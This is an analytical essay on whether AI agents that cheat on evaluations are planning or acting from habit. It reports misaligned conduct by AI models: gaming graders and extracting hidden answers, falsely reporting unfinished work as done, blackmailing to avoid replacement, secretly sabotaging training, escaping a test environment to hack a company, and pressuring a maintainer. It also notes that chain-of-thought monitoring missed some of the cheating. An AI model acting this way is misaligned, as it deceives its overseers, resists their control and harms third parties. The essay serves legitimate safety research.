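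In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published newer figures from 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring or cross a boundary. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

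Cheating can be common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

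METR saw the model's raw chain of thought and noted substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, but the model may not have been comparing honest and dishonest options. The clearest published example of such a comparison is still from the late o3 checkpoint, which predicted what the grader would accept and then broke a promise. The AI Security Institute found that reading the reasoning missed some cases of cheating, so a model may also cheat without writing anything that reveals it.

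### The criteria, case by case

Taking the quoted reasoning at face value gives the following:

| Criterion | Chess | Blackmail | Secret sabotage | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fair play or tampering | Few, since the scenario ruled most out | Cancelling openly or acting secretly | In some traces |
| Scoring | By whether it counts as a win | By whether it prevents the replacement | By whether it stops the training | By whether it will pass |
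| Lookahead | Fair play will lose | A threat may change the decision | Colleagues will restart the run | What the grader will accept |
| Backtracking | Abandons fair play | Not clear | Abandons the open option | Sometimes, after honest attempts fail |
| Decisive use | Not tested | Some evidence from inserted sentences | Not tested | Little direct evidence |
| Fixed target | Winning, for one game | For one scenario | For one scenario | Perhaps passing, across many tasks |

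The first three criteria are easy to find in the text, at least in the passages that researchers chose to publish. The last row depends on where each objective came from. In chess, it came from the prompt. In the blackmail tests, Lynch found that either a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's or a threat to replace the model was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In the second case, nobody had told the model to protect itself. The sabotage case is harder to classify because Gemini may have learned its concern about consent in training, or adopted it because the message history attributed it to Gemini.

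### Did the experimenters supply the goal?

Critics argue that such experiments provide little evidence about models' own goals, because the experimenters either gave the model its goal or wrote a story in which misbehaviour was the obvious next step. Ward describes the chess models as pursuing the objective they were given, and nothing in the quoted trace suggests they had another.

A supplied goal can still lead to harmful means. People often give AI systems goals and rarely list every method they would object to. The version of the danger argument about searching for powerful plans applies no matter who provides the objective. The chess games give almost no support to the versions about a lasting inner goal.

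The objection about staging is more serious for the blackmail tests. Mowshowitz summarises an exchange between Evan Hubinger and the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who called the tests unserious and wrote more realistic versions, expecting the misbehaviour to disappear. Claude Opus 4 still often acted to preserve itself. However, in at least one of these versions, a prompt line about what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals made a large difference. Lynch replied that the original blackmail persists without the line, but the line's effect in the rewritten version suggests that a short phrase can give a model something close to an objective.

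Hubinger, who worked on the tests, accepts that much of the behaviour probably comes from the model predicting what would happen next in a text like the one it was given. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation. It now thinks that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible, and that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text.

If the model was only continuing a story, it may have written a comparison of options because a character in that story would make one. The drop in blackmail after sentences expressing doubt were inserted into the reasoning doesn't rule this out. A story in which the character starts to have doubts usually ends differently, so a model that was only continuing the story would also blackmail less often. The text would then affect the choice even though the model wasn't scoring its options against an objective of its own.

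Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. This seems to count against the idea that the models were knowingly playing along. But a model can continue a story without identifying it as one, and it may behave well because it suspects a test. Claude's own conclusion also determined which group each run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini acted secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, but these are too few runs to show a difference.

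AI agents have also used harmful means outside staged scenarios. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluators had supplied that goal, but the break-in was real. These accounts show that a supplied goal can lead to harm outside the test, but they are too brief to establish how the agents weighed their options.

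### Cheating without much deliberation

In much everyday cheating, the text contains no weighing of options. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 skipped the harder parts and announced that it had finished, typically without giving a reason. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately said no. The model could tell that the work was incomplete but had still declared it finished. The essay attributes such behaviour mostly to a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, rather than to one coherent goal.

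How often models cheat also depends on the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks, and more models tended to try cheating on the harder ones. It reports no attempts on two tasks, both among the easiest by its measure. Cheating is therefore not a reflex that appears on every task, but it could still be a habit that some tasks trigger.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a possible trigger for cheating. The researchers used 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, to extract an activation pattern that tracks how badly a task is going. The pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. When the researchers weakened it moderately, the agent still considered the tests impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. When they weakened it strongly, the agent stopped cheating, but only because it no longer noticed its own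 failures.

A planner would need a signal like this too, because it has to detect that one approach is failing before it looks for another. The effect of the strong intervention is therefore consistent with either a search or a habit. The effect of the moderate one fits a habit better, because an agent that chose by comparing expected results shouldn't spend longer on fixes that it still expects to fail. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the intervention may also have changed how much weight the agent gave to failure.

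Agents can also pick up cheating by imitation. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports on 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. After seeing an accepted cheating solution, 94% of coding agents copied it. They kept cheating on new problems and after rejection. A planner might copy a method it had just seen succeed, but it should become less willing to do so once the method stops working.

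A direct test would be to give agents a working method of cheating, let them use it several times, and then tell them that the grader now detects it and gives no credit. An agent that chooses by predicted results should drop the method immediately, while one acting from habit might repeat the new rule correctly in its chain of thought and cheat anyway.
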